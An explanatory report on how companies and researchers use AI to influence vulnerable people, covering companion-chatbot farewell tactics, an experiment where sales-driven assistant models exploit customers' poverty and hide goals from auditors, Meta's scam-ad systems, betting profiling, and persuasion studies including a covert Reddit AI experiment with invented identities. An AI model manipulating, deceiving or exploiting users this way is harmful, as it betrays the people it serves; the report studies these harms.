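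On apps that host many characters, a chatbot may also cling to people because a user wrote its character that way. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. If a user had written one as a possessive boyfriend, the company may never have seen the description, and his fans would have chosen him for the clinging. This can't explain Replika's 31%, since Replika offers each user a single companion.

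Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. This shows that companion apps don't have to manipulate users into staying. De Freitas and colleagues take the result as evidence that a designer's aims affect how an app behaves. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and had no advertisements or paid extras at the time. But it may also use a different model and different instructions, so we can't tell from this one app whether its business or its technology explains the result.

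The mix of tactics is weak evidence against careful design. In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated a fictional app. The arm-grabbing reply raised their intention to quit the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale, while the hint of something unsaid had no significant effect. A company that had tested its farewells would probably choose the hint, which keeps people longest and annoys them least. In the audit, the category that includes such hints made up only about 16% of manipulative replies, compared with 13% for physical restraint. This looks more like habits that nobody had tuned, although fans of dramatic characters may react differently from people imagining an app.

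In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas worries about the effective hints because people rarely notice them. He expects an app with an incentive to use such tactics to keep doing so unless customers catch on. The audit can't confirm this prediction about companies' behaviour. Company records could, and they would look different depending on whether designers ordered the tactics or training produced them.

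| Evidence | If ordered | If tolerated | If unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Tell it to delay users who say goodbye | Don't mention goodbyes | Don't mention goodbyes |
| Test results | Compare farewells by how long users stay | Reveal the clinging before or after release | Never cover farewells |
| Internal messages | Staff propose or approve the tactic | Staff report it and managers leave it alone | Nobody brings it up |

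An investigator can't distinguish the last two cases by the instructions alone and also needs the tests and messages. The audit came out in August 2025, and any company that has read it can no longer claim it hadn't noticed the pattern. If the company then leaves the replies unchanged because they keep people on the app, that is directed use.

### Why the conversation alone won't tell

An outsider without company records can examine only the chat. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how much an auditor can learn from it. They had 15 language models play customer-service assistants in 540 invented situations, each with two options. They first recorded which option a model recommended on its own, then told it to get the customer to choose the other.

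In one example, an airline passenger who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal, but with the goal it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

Fourteen of the 15 models followed such goals. To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared each vulnerable customer with a matched one who said the opposite, for example that money was no issue:

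targeting = (rise in exploitation for vulnerable customers) − (rise for matched customers)

Each rise is the difference in the assistant's behaviour with and without the goal. Across the nine open-source models, the effect was 6.7 percentage points for customers in distress and 10.4 points for those short of money. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money worries in this way. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goals in at most 2.1% of replies, so the behaviour is avoidable.

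The basic instruction named only the option to sell and did not mention distress or poverty. An investigator who searched an operator's instructions for words like "lonely" or "broke" would find nothing, even though the assistant was using the customer's poverty to sell. The operator directed the assistant to influence customers, but the tactic of using their poverty came from the model. Whether the operator also directed the exploitation depends on whether it learned of the tactic and let it continue.

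The researchers then trained detection software on the conversations. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 50% is guessing. When the assistant had orders to hide its goal, the software still scored about 90% at detecting exploitation. It did much worse at telling whether an operator's goal lay behind the sales push, scoring 61% on the open-source models and 53% on models from OpenAI and Google. Two human annotators did little better, answering 56% and 66% correctly on a sample of 50 hidden-goal replies.

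Models sometimes push an option without being told to. Even with no goal, the open-source ones steered customers towards the option they did not normally recommend in 13.9% of replies. Training the software on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the figure from 53% to 84%, but an auditor would need examples of how a particular company hides its goals. The customers were invented and each conversation had only one reply, so a longer chat might reveal more or less.

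A company can test whether its instructions cause the clinging or the pressure by running the same model on the same messages with and without those instructions. If the behavior remains without them, the cause is the model's training or the character's description. Outsiders can rarely run this test on a commercial app because they have neither the instructions nor the exact model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register their assistants' commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up.

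### What Meta's documents disclose

Meta offers AI companions on its social media platforms. In August 2025 Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", on what staff and contractors should accept when they build and train the company's chatbots. Its rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, as Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) also reports. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

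Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson quoted by PC Gamer called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". The company said its policies prohibit content that sexualises children.

Allowing a reply is different from ordering a chatbot to produce it, and according to the document, its standards don't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies. But such a rule can affect training, because if a contractor marks a flirtatious reply to a thirteen-year-old as acceptable, the model isn't trained to stop producing it. The document is strong evidence that Meta's written standards tolerated the behaviour. Someone had written a rule about the behaviour, so it is hard to call it unnoticed, although the approval of 200 pages doesn't prove that every approver had read that passage.

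Court filings add evidence about what managers knew. In January 2026, internal Meta documents became public from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general over harm to children on the company's platforms. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. An employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the feature off. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that he rejected the controls but also opposed "explicit" conversations with minors.

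Some of the warnings were about a serious problem other than chatbots exploiting their users. The Western Journal, for example, quotes the head of Meta's child safety policy, who objected in January 2024 to letting adults create romantic companions that play minors. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture".

If the filing is accurate, Meta's management knew of a risk to young users, whose age makes them plainly vulnerable, and accepted it. The company may well benefit from companions that keep teenagers on the platform. But neither the filing nor the rules, as reported, includes an instruction to use romance to keep children talking, or a test of whether romance had that effect. Zuckerberg's opposition to explicit conversations also suggests that he did not want the worst of what the staff had warned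 about. The evidence fits the view that management tolerated the risk much better than the view that it ordered chatbots to exploit children.

Fortune (2026) reports that in March a Santa Fe jury in the same lawsuit found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The case concerned the safety of Meta's platforms and what the company had said about it, so the verdict doesn't establish that its chatbots exploited anyone.

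More evidence about the chatbots may exist. Before the trial, New Mexico alleged that Meta had refused to hand over all its internal records on chatbots that reportedly had sexualised conversations with children and teenagers. Meta's lawyers replied that the records were irrelevant and fell outside an earlier court order, according to Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*.

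## Advertising aimed at likely scam victims and problem gamblers

Lawful companies can also use AI to influence vulnerable people, without a chatbot or a fake persona. Advertising companies use prediction models to decide who sees an offer, and these models can find vulnerable people even if nobody has identified them as vulnerable. Internal records describe two cases, one involving scam advertisements on Meta's platforms and the other a British betting company's emails to a man with a gambling problem.

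### How a prediction model finds vulnerable people

A company trains the model on records of past offers. Each record describes a customer and an offer, and notes whether the customer responded. Training gives each detail about the customer a weight, and the model uses these weights to estimate how likely someone is to respond to the next offer. In a simple version, called logistic regression, it adds up the weights to get a score *s* and turns the score into a probability:

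chance of responding = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a betting company's model gives every customer a starting score of −4. It adds 1.5 if the customer played after midnight this week, 1.2 if he deposited more money within an hour of losing, and 0.8 if he opened the last email. A customer who did none of these has a 1.8% chance of taking up a free bet. One who did all three scores −0.5, which gives a 38% chance, so the company sends him the offer.

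Nothing in this model refers to addiction, and the company may have no record of who is addicted. But people who can't stop gambling often play late and chase their losses, and they may be quick to accept a free bet. If 20 of 1,000 customers are problem gamblers and 15 of them are among the 50 highest scorers, then when the company emails those 50, 30% of the recipients have a gambling problem, compared with 2% of all customers. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained singled out gullible users by their favourite colour in much the same way.

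A high score is still weak evidence that any one person is vulnerable. A rich man who bets for fun may respond to gambling ads as readily as an addict, and the model gives them similar scores.

On a social media platform, these predictions also help decide which advertiser wins the auction for each space. Suppose a fake investment scheme will pay $20 for every person who signs up. If Nora has a 2% chance of signing up, showing her the advertisement is worth up to 40 cents to the scheme. Carol's chance is 0.1%, so the scheme would pay at most 2 cents to reach her. If a shoe shop offers 12 cents to reach either woman, Carol will see the shop's advertisement and Nora will see the scheme's. The fraudster doesn't need to know anything about Nora, because the platform's model predicts who is likely to sign up.

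### Meta's scam advertisements

In November 2025 Horwitz, who had reported on Meta's chatbot rules that August, described internal Meta documents about fraud on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. His articles, including one written with Engen Tham, appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and that these earned the company about $7 billion a year.

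The $16 billion estimate covers advertisements for illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as scams. The $7 billion covers only scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud. The 15 billion appears to count views, so an advertisement that a million people see counts a million times. More than three billion people use Meta's apps each day, so the average is fewer than five views per person.

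Some people probably see many more than that. According to the documents, users who click on a scam advertisement are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system chooses advertisements based on a user's interests. Which? (2025), a British consumer organisation, warned that a single click can lead to many more scams. If Nora clicks on the investment scheme because she is worried about her pension, the system treats the click as a sign that she is interested in investing, which makes it easier for other fraudsters to reach her.

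Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If those estimates were accurate, 90 out of 100 advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudulent were frauds, and the rule let all 100 stay. A small advertiser could also promote financial fraud without being banned until Meta had flagged it at least eight times, and some large spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

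Meta charged suspected fraudsters who fell below the threshold more to win an auction, which it called "penalty bids". Suppose the penalty doubles the price the investment scheme must pay to beat the shoe shop, from 12 cents to 24. Ben has a 1% chance of signing up, so reaching him is worth only 20 cents to the scheme, which no longer bids enough to win. Reaching Nora is worth 40 cents, so she still sees the scam, and Meta earns twice as much for showing it to her. The penalty protects Ben but not Nora, who is more likely to fall for the scheme. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said that tests in the months after the policy began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. This is consistent with the example, where fewer people also see the scam.

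In a February 2025 document, Meta also told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million. Meta estimated that the scam advertisements with the most legal risk earned $3.5 billion every six months. Within the limit, the team could have removed less than 4% of that revenue, unless other advertisers made up some of the loss by buying the vacated space. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Another of Meta's plans gives his answer some support. The company aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would be hard to do if 0.15% were the most it would give up.

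### What Meta did about fraud from China

Meta's business with Chinese advertisers provides the best evidence of what it could have done about scam ads. China blocks Meta's platforms but lets Chinese advertisers use them to reach people abroad. In 2024, Meta calculated that about 19% of its Chinese advertising revenue came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. According to a document from late 2024, the team was then "asked to pause" after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

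In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 advertising accounts had brought in $28 million in a month from advertisements that broke the rules. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protection as Meta's partners. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the Chinese partners who controlled those accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month. Stone said these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

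Stone also said the China team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. As evidence of progress, he said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Reports are a doubtful measure, though, because users who get no answer may stop reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

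According to the documents, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was already investigating Meta over ads for financial scams. After the November article, two US senators urged the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate and take enforcement action where appropriate.

Horwitz also tested Meta's controls himself. He used agencies that resell access to Meta's advertising accounts to buy advertisements promising a 10% weekly return. More than 20,000 people saw the advertisements, which Meta's systems offered to improve with AI.

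### The betting company's emails

The claimant in the betting case, known as RTM to protect his identity, sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG). UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports that he called himself a "recovering online gambling addict" and that time limits restricted his claim to roughly 2017 and 2018. He learned how SBG had used his data from records he requested and then from documents disclosed in the lawsuit.

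The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reports that the data filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets and he received at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018. SBG began sending him marketing on 28 July 2017, so he received an average of more than two and a half emails a day. The Guardian puts his losses at £46,000, but Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* gives a similar figure for ten years of gambling, so £46,000 can't be the amount he lost because of the emails in 2017 and 2018.

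SBG kept about 500 continuously updated behavioural data points on each customer, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. Its marketing staff used them to build *propensity models*, which predict what a customer will do next. One estimated whether someone who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them, and another whether a bingo player would try side games. A third flagged customers with "abnormally high activity" on a product so that SBG could improve its offers to them. Staff monitored customers' responses to the marketing and added them to the models' data, so when RTM gambled more, SBG had more reason to send him offers.

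SBG's models classed RTM as a "high-value" customer. The Guardian found in the court documents that when he stopped using the site, the company wanted to "win back" his custom. A separate system was supposed to stop marketing to customers at high risk of harm, but it never identified him. The trial judge found that the spending limits it used to detect risk were too high for a man of his means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get.

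The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, lists SBG's propensity models among the systems allegedly involved. These models, from 2017, may have been no more complicated than the logistic regression above, but they count as AI if the term includes any system that learns from data whom to target.

### What the judges decided

In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that RTM had not given legally effective consent to the cookies, the use of his data or the marketing. He had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner, and SBG's records showed that he later ticked boxes accepting its terms and privacy notice. She held that this wasn't enough, because his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. She held that the profiling was unlawful too, because it was "parasitic" on the collection of his data and the delivery of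 the marketing, and he had not validly consented to either.

She left the decision on RTM's compensation to a later hearing. She also did not find that SBG had grounds to know he was a problem gambler.

On 21 April 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned her decision on all five grounds SBG raised. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the court explained that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the customer clearly indicated agreement, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to show what the customer was thinking, and the customer's personal vulnerability is irrelevant to the test.

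In the leading judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, Warby (2026) gave a practical reason for this. If hidden addiction could invalidate consent, even a company with the best possible system could never be sure it was acting lawfully. The same would apply to a shop that sells alcohol, or to any company whose customer ticked the consent box because someone was threatening him. Warby also rejected an argument from SBG and the UK's data protection regulator that a customer's vulnerability should count if the company knew or ought to have known about it. He thought such knowledge might instead make the use of the data unfair, which is a separate legal question.

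In the appeal, Warby found no evidence that SBG used cookies for the emails and offers RTM complained about. SBG built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. Computer Weekly's early coverage had described SBG as using cookie data to profile RTM for direct marketing.

SBG is therefore not liable at present, but RTM's claim that it used his data unfairly is still open. SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026) reported that the High Court would have to consider the case again. RTM has also appealed to the Supreme Court, which gave him permission in part on 28 September 2026. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists the meaning of consent as one of the three issues in his appeal, but doesn't specify which ones the court agreed to hear.

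The reversal does much less to weaken the evidence about what SBG did, because the emails, the models and the "high-value" label are facts about its business that don't depend on how the law defines consent.

### The two cases against the four requirements

| What has to be shown | Meta's scam advertisements | SBG's marketing to RTM |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody used an AI system | Yes, to choose who sees each advertisement | Yes, if propensity models count as AI |
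| A person directed it at the target or people like them | The fraudsters did; Meta's part depends on what its managers knew | SBG directed marketing at him, but no court has found that it knew of his problem |
| Vulnerability was the lever | Plausible, but the documents don't describe the victims | Well supported by his evidence, which the trial judge accepted |
| Harm or gain | Strong evidence of both | SBG gained, but how much the marketing added to his losses is undecided |

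The fraudsters who advertise on Meta's platforms are the easiest to judge. Someone who pays for sign-ups to a fake investment scheme gives Meta's ad system only a goal, but he can't reach that goal honestly, so he is directing the system at whoever will believe him. There is also evidence of harm. In May 2025, Meta's own safety staff estimated that one in three successful scams in the US used its platforms. The FBI seized $214 million from the promoters of one stock fraud that had found victims through Facebook and Instagram ads.

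The evidence that these fraudsters exploited a vulnerability is weaker. People who click on a scam may be lonely or in debt, but they may also be curious or in a hurry. To show that the system finds vulnerable people, researchers would need data on who sees these advertisements most often, for example whether recently bereaved users see them more than others of the same age.

The evidence of vulnerability is much better in RTM's case. The trial judge found that his response to the marketing was "intimately bound up with his own problematic gambling behaviour", and accepted that he wanted the marketing and perhaps craved it. Warby used this to argue that RTM had in fact wished to consent. But it also supports the view that he was exploited, because craving offers would make a problem gambler easy to influence against his own interest.

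### Whether a revenue goal is enough

A company that sets a revenue goal isn't necessarily directing exploitation. Even by its own over-inclusive estimate, Meta earned about 90% of its revenue from other advertisements, so it could try to grow without relying on fraud. A betting company could do the same if it made most of its money from people who could afford to lose it. If most of its profit came from addicts, managers who knew this would have a much weaker excuse, because they could hardly meet an ambitious target without those customers.

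The limit on Meta's vetting team is more troubling than an ordinary revenue goal because it covered all the revenue lost by blocking advertisers, including revenue from real scams. Any company that blocks suspicious advertisers will block some honest ones, and it is reasonable to limit those mistakes. But Meta could have done that by limiting only the number of honest advertisers blocked, while letting staff remove as much fraud as they could find. If the limit was binding, somebody at Meta had decided how much money from fraud the company was prepared to lose.

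When a company continues after learning of the effect, that is stronger evidence of direction, and the China episode meets most of the conditions in Ashton's test of intent. Meta could have acted otherwise, since its team had already halved the problem. It measured the results, its staff had warned of growing harm, and it earned money from the advertisements. In February 2025, its managers said the company would permanently tolerate higher levels of misconduct from Chinese advertisers. This is good evidence that Meta knowingly accepted fraud against its users, though Stone says the decision was part of an effort to focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

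However, to count as directing a system to exploit vulnerable people, Meta would have to do more than accept fraud. Someone with the power to change the personalisation system would have to know that it was steering scams towards people who were easy to deceive, and leave it that way. The documents come close to showing this, because staff had noted that people who click on scams see more of them, but there is no record of a decision to leave the system unchanged. If an engineer had proposed to stop personalising advertisements from suspected fraudsters, and a manager had refused because of the cost, Meta's use of the system would count as directed.

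SBG's witnesses accepted at trial the more general point that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk. This doesn't prove that anyone at the company thought so in 2017, or recognised RTM as one of them. SBG also had a system for stopping marketing to people at risk, though its limits were useless for a man on a modest income. On this evidence, the company looks careless. It would look worse if managers had been told that the limits missed poorer customers and had kept those limits because the customers were profitable. The UK data protection regulator found no evidence that SBG deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers, but its investigation concerned the use of cookies in early 2023, several years after the emails to RTM.

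### What internal documents can show

Internal documents are the best evidence of what a company knew, because staff usually write them before anyone has accused the company of anything. They are also dated, so if a memo about harm is from April and the decision to continue is from November, the company can't say it learned of the harm only after that decision. A model's output can't show what managers knew. Nora's advertisements would look the same whether Meta's managers had studied the problem for years or never heard of it.

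Leaked documents can still mislead, because somebody chose which ones to leak. Suppose managers receive ten proposals to remove scams and accept eight. A reporter who sees only the two refusals will get a false picture of the company, even if both are genuine. A document may also be a draft that nobody adopted, or an estimate that was later corrected. Safety staff may exaggerate a problem to get a larger budget, and managers may understate it to avoid spending.

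Stone made this kind of objection when he said that the documents "present a selective view", but he didn't call them forgeries. Horwitz also reported documents favorable to Meta, including its targets for reducing scams and managers' praise for staff who had reduced them. Fortune (2025) and Which? give the same figures but don't independently confirm them, since both took them from the leak that Reuters reported.

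RTM's documents were tested more thoroughly than Meta's, because SBG could submit its own records and call witnesses, and RTM's lawyers could question those witnesses. SBG used this process to show that cookies had not shaped its emails. Nobody outside Meta has had a similar chance to test the late 2024 document about the China team. Reuters could not find out what Zuckerberg had said, and his order to fight scams everywhere could have led managers to close a team that worked on one country. His original message would be better evidence than either the document or Stone's explanation of it.

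## Experiments on how much AI adds to manipulation

Chat logs, complaints and internal documents record what happened to a victim, but not what would have happened without AI. To support a claim that AI made the manipulation more effective, researchers have to estimate that outcome by studying similar people whom a human approached in a similar way.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a fraudster has the addresses of 2,000 widows and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether a chatbot writes her letters or he does. Of the roughly 1,000 widows in each group, 60 send money in the chatbot group and 30 in the other. Because the widows were assigned at random, the groups should be alike, including in wealth and loneliness, so the best estimate is that the chatbot added 30 victims. Someone who saw only the chatbot group would attribute all 60 victims to the chatbot.

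A randomized experiment can't show that AI adds to manipulation unless it compares the AI with a person. The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues measures the effect of a chatbot's tactic without that comparison, and a person using the same tactic might have kept people talking just as long.

Even a fair test of persuasiveness covers only part of what AI can add:

money taken = people contacted × share who pay × average payment

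An experiment that compares one chatbot letter with one human letter measures only the last two factors. It doesn't count people like Margaret, whom Ruth's fraudster had time to reach only because he used the chatbot.

### A week of texting with a person and an LLM

Gressel and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a romance scam, alongside their interviews with insiders. They recruited volunteers through one researcher's university and its networks, and described the study as being about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed that both were people. One was a person from the university, and the other was an LLM agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that made its texts look like a person's.

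Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. They offered emotional support, kept in regular contact and gradually shared invented personal details, but the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake trading platform in a real scam.

Thirty-two people enrolled, but 10 withdrew because the study took too much time or they lost interest. The remaining 22 rated both partners on standard questionnaires about trust and connection. They trusted the LLM more overall (p = 0.007), which means that if people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in a thousand. The difference was clearest for emotional trust. The LLM also scored higher on reliability, but chance could more easily explain that difference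 (p = 0.076). One volunteer described the LLM as "almost addictive".

The LLM persuaded 46% of the 22 volunteers (about 10) to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18% (about 4).

A difference of six people is weak evidence, and how weak depends on how many people installed both apps. Only volunteers who installed exactly one app show which partner had more influence. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's, then six people installed only the LLM's and nobody installed only the human's. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. But if only three of the four installed both, the split is seven to one, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

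The withdrawals are less of a problem than they look, because each volunteer had both partners, so anyone who left was lost from both sides of the comparison. If all 10 would have refused both apps, the rates fall to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human, but the gap is still six people. To close it, six of the 10 would have had to install only the human's app. However, people who finish a week of compulsory texting may enjoy texting more than most, which could favour the AI because it is always ready to chat.

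A more serious weakness is that the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the LLM a productivity app, each with a different pretext. Some volunteers may have had more use for one app than the other. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping the apps for half the volunteers. The trust scores depend much less on the choice of app, so they are the better evidence.

The human partners were also beginners, with six hours of training over two days. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, under forced labour, a desperate motive to succeed. But the compounds also take on inexperienced workers and expect them to handle dozens of conversations at once. An LLM might beat these distracted beginners by more than it beat the attentive ones in the experiment. The experiment doesn't show whether it would beat the experienced staff who take over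 targets from them.

### Phishing emails to older volunteers

In 2025 Harvard researcher Fred Heiding and Reuters tested AI-written phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a malicious link. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that about 11% of the 108 older Americans who took part clicked, or roughly 12 people. According to the article's note on methods, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), the participants came from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. All had agreed to receive emails for a behavioural study. Reporters generated dozens of emails with five chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive.

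The published account doesn't mention a comparison group that received emails written by people. The test therefore shows that AI-written emails can deceive some older people, but not whether they deceive more older people than emails written by fraudsters would.

Reuters mentions a finding by the security company Proofpoint that 5.8% of the test scam emails its clients sent to their own employees succeeded. That is a share of emails, whereas the 11% is a share of people, each of whom received several emails, so the two figures don't show that AI doubled the success rate. If each email had a 3% chance of getting a click, someone who received four would have an 11% chance of clicking at least once (1 − 0.97⁴). The AI-written emails might therefore have done worse than Proofpoint's. Proofpoint's figure also comes from employees, who differ from retired people in many ways.

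The test also leaves unclear whether age made the recipients more vulnerable. The reporters asked for emails aimed at older people, but Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on an offer of discounts for seniors, couldn't explain why he did. "I don't really need a discount," he said.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier experiment co-authored by Heiding, did include human writers. It tested emails tailored to each recipient using information that an AI tool had gathered. The experiment had 101 participants. 54% of the people sent fully automated emails clicked, as did 54% of those sent emails by human experts and 12% of those sent control emails. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only about 25 people, so the true difference between AI and experts could easily be 20 points in either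 direction. The best estimate is that AI was no more persuasive than the experts, though it was faster.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

People may behave differently when they know they are in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided this problem by not telling participants about the experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view has changed awards the successful comment a "delta".

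*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes three versions of the AI. The first received only the post. The second also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The researchers trained the third on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies and chose one, which a researcher checked.

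| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with the author's inferred traits | 18% |
| AI with the post alone | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users of the forum | 3% |

The draft describes the AI as three to six times as persuasive as people. But the researchers randomly assigned posts only among the three AI versions, not between AI and people. The human rate counts every direct reply by any user, however late or careless. If a post attracts 33 human replies and its author awards one delta, the human rate is 3%, even though a person changed the author's mind. A fairer test would have randomly assigned each post to an AI or a skilled person.

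The comparison with the forum's best debaters is stronger evidence. The AI that used inferred traits had a higher success rate than 98% of users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. But these users still chose which posts to answer, and the AI answered only posts that needed no recent knowledge.

The researchers also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, because users had deleted the rest. If people who were annoyed by the replies deleted their posts more often than people who were persuaded, the AI's reported success rate would be too high. The Decoder gives totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. This is lower than the researchers' rate, probably because the total includes follow-up comments in the same discussions.

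The random assignment does allow one fair comparison, between the AI that knew the author's traits and the one that didn't. The difference was about one percentage point, far too small to distinguish from chance in groups of roughly 160. Argyle (2025) likewise found that tailoring political messages made them little more persuasive than a single generic message. These results count against the idea that AI is persuasive mainly because it can fit a message to a person's demographic group, but they don't rule out an effect from knowing something more personal, such as that someone's husband has just died.

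The AI also invented identities. The moderators' public statement, archived as AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists comments in which it claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. One comment gave a made-up account of being abused at 15 by a woman of 22.

### Why the researchers did not publish

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after posting most or all of the comments. The researchers said telling people beforehand would have made the study impossible, and apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The moderators complained to the university and said they would have refused permission. They also objected that the researchers had switched from arguments based on people's values to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again.

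According to Swissinfo, the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" when a researcher presented it in April 2024 as one of four planned tests. It advised the team to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the findings important. The moderators then made the matter public. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler disputes that the study was low-risk and says it caused harm. Reddit's chief lawyer announced legal demands. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports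 the university's statement that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish.

The protest was mainly about consent and deception, although the moderators also criticised the study's design. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that the 18% is wrong. The lack of a random human comparison is a better reason to distrust the claimed advantage over people.

The experiment was itself a human-directed use of AI, since the researchers decided whom to influence and how, and checked the comments before posting them. It was also manipulation, at least where the AI invented a life story, because readers gave weight to experience that didn't exist. The researchers' defence, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, was that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. That doesn't answer the objection, because a comment with a sound argument can still include a false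 claim about who is making it.

The case for exploitation is weakest on vulnerability. The people who received these comments had asked for counterarguments, and being willing to change one's mind doesn't normally make a person easier to influence against their own interest. Age, ethnicity and politics are also group traits, and the AI was about as persuasive without them. The case would be stronger if the researchers had sent the invented abuse story to someone who had disclosed real abuse, because they would then have been using that person's trauma. The list of invented identities doesn't show that they did. The researchers stood to gain a publication, and whether they harmed the users is disputed. On this evidence, they wronged people by deceiving them, but did not clearly exploit a vulnerability.

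### AI against debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that the Reddit study lacked by randomly assigning people to text with an AI or a human, without telling them which. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for around 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

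| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The best-performing humans could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After more coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by about four points.

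The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

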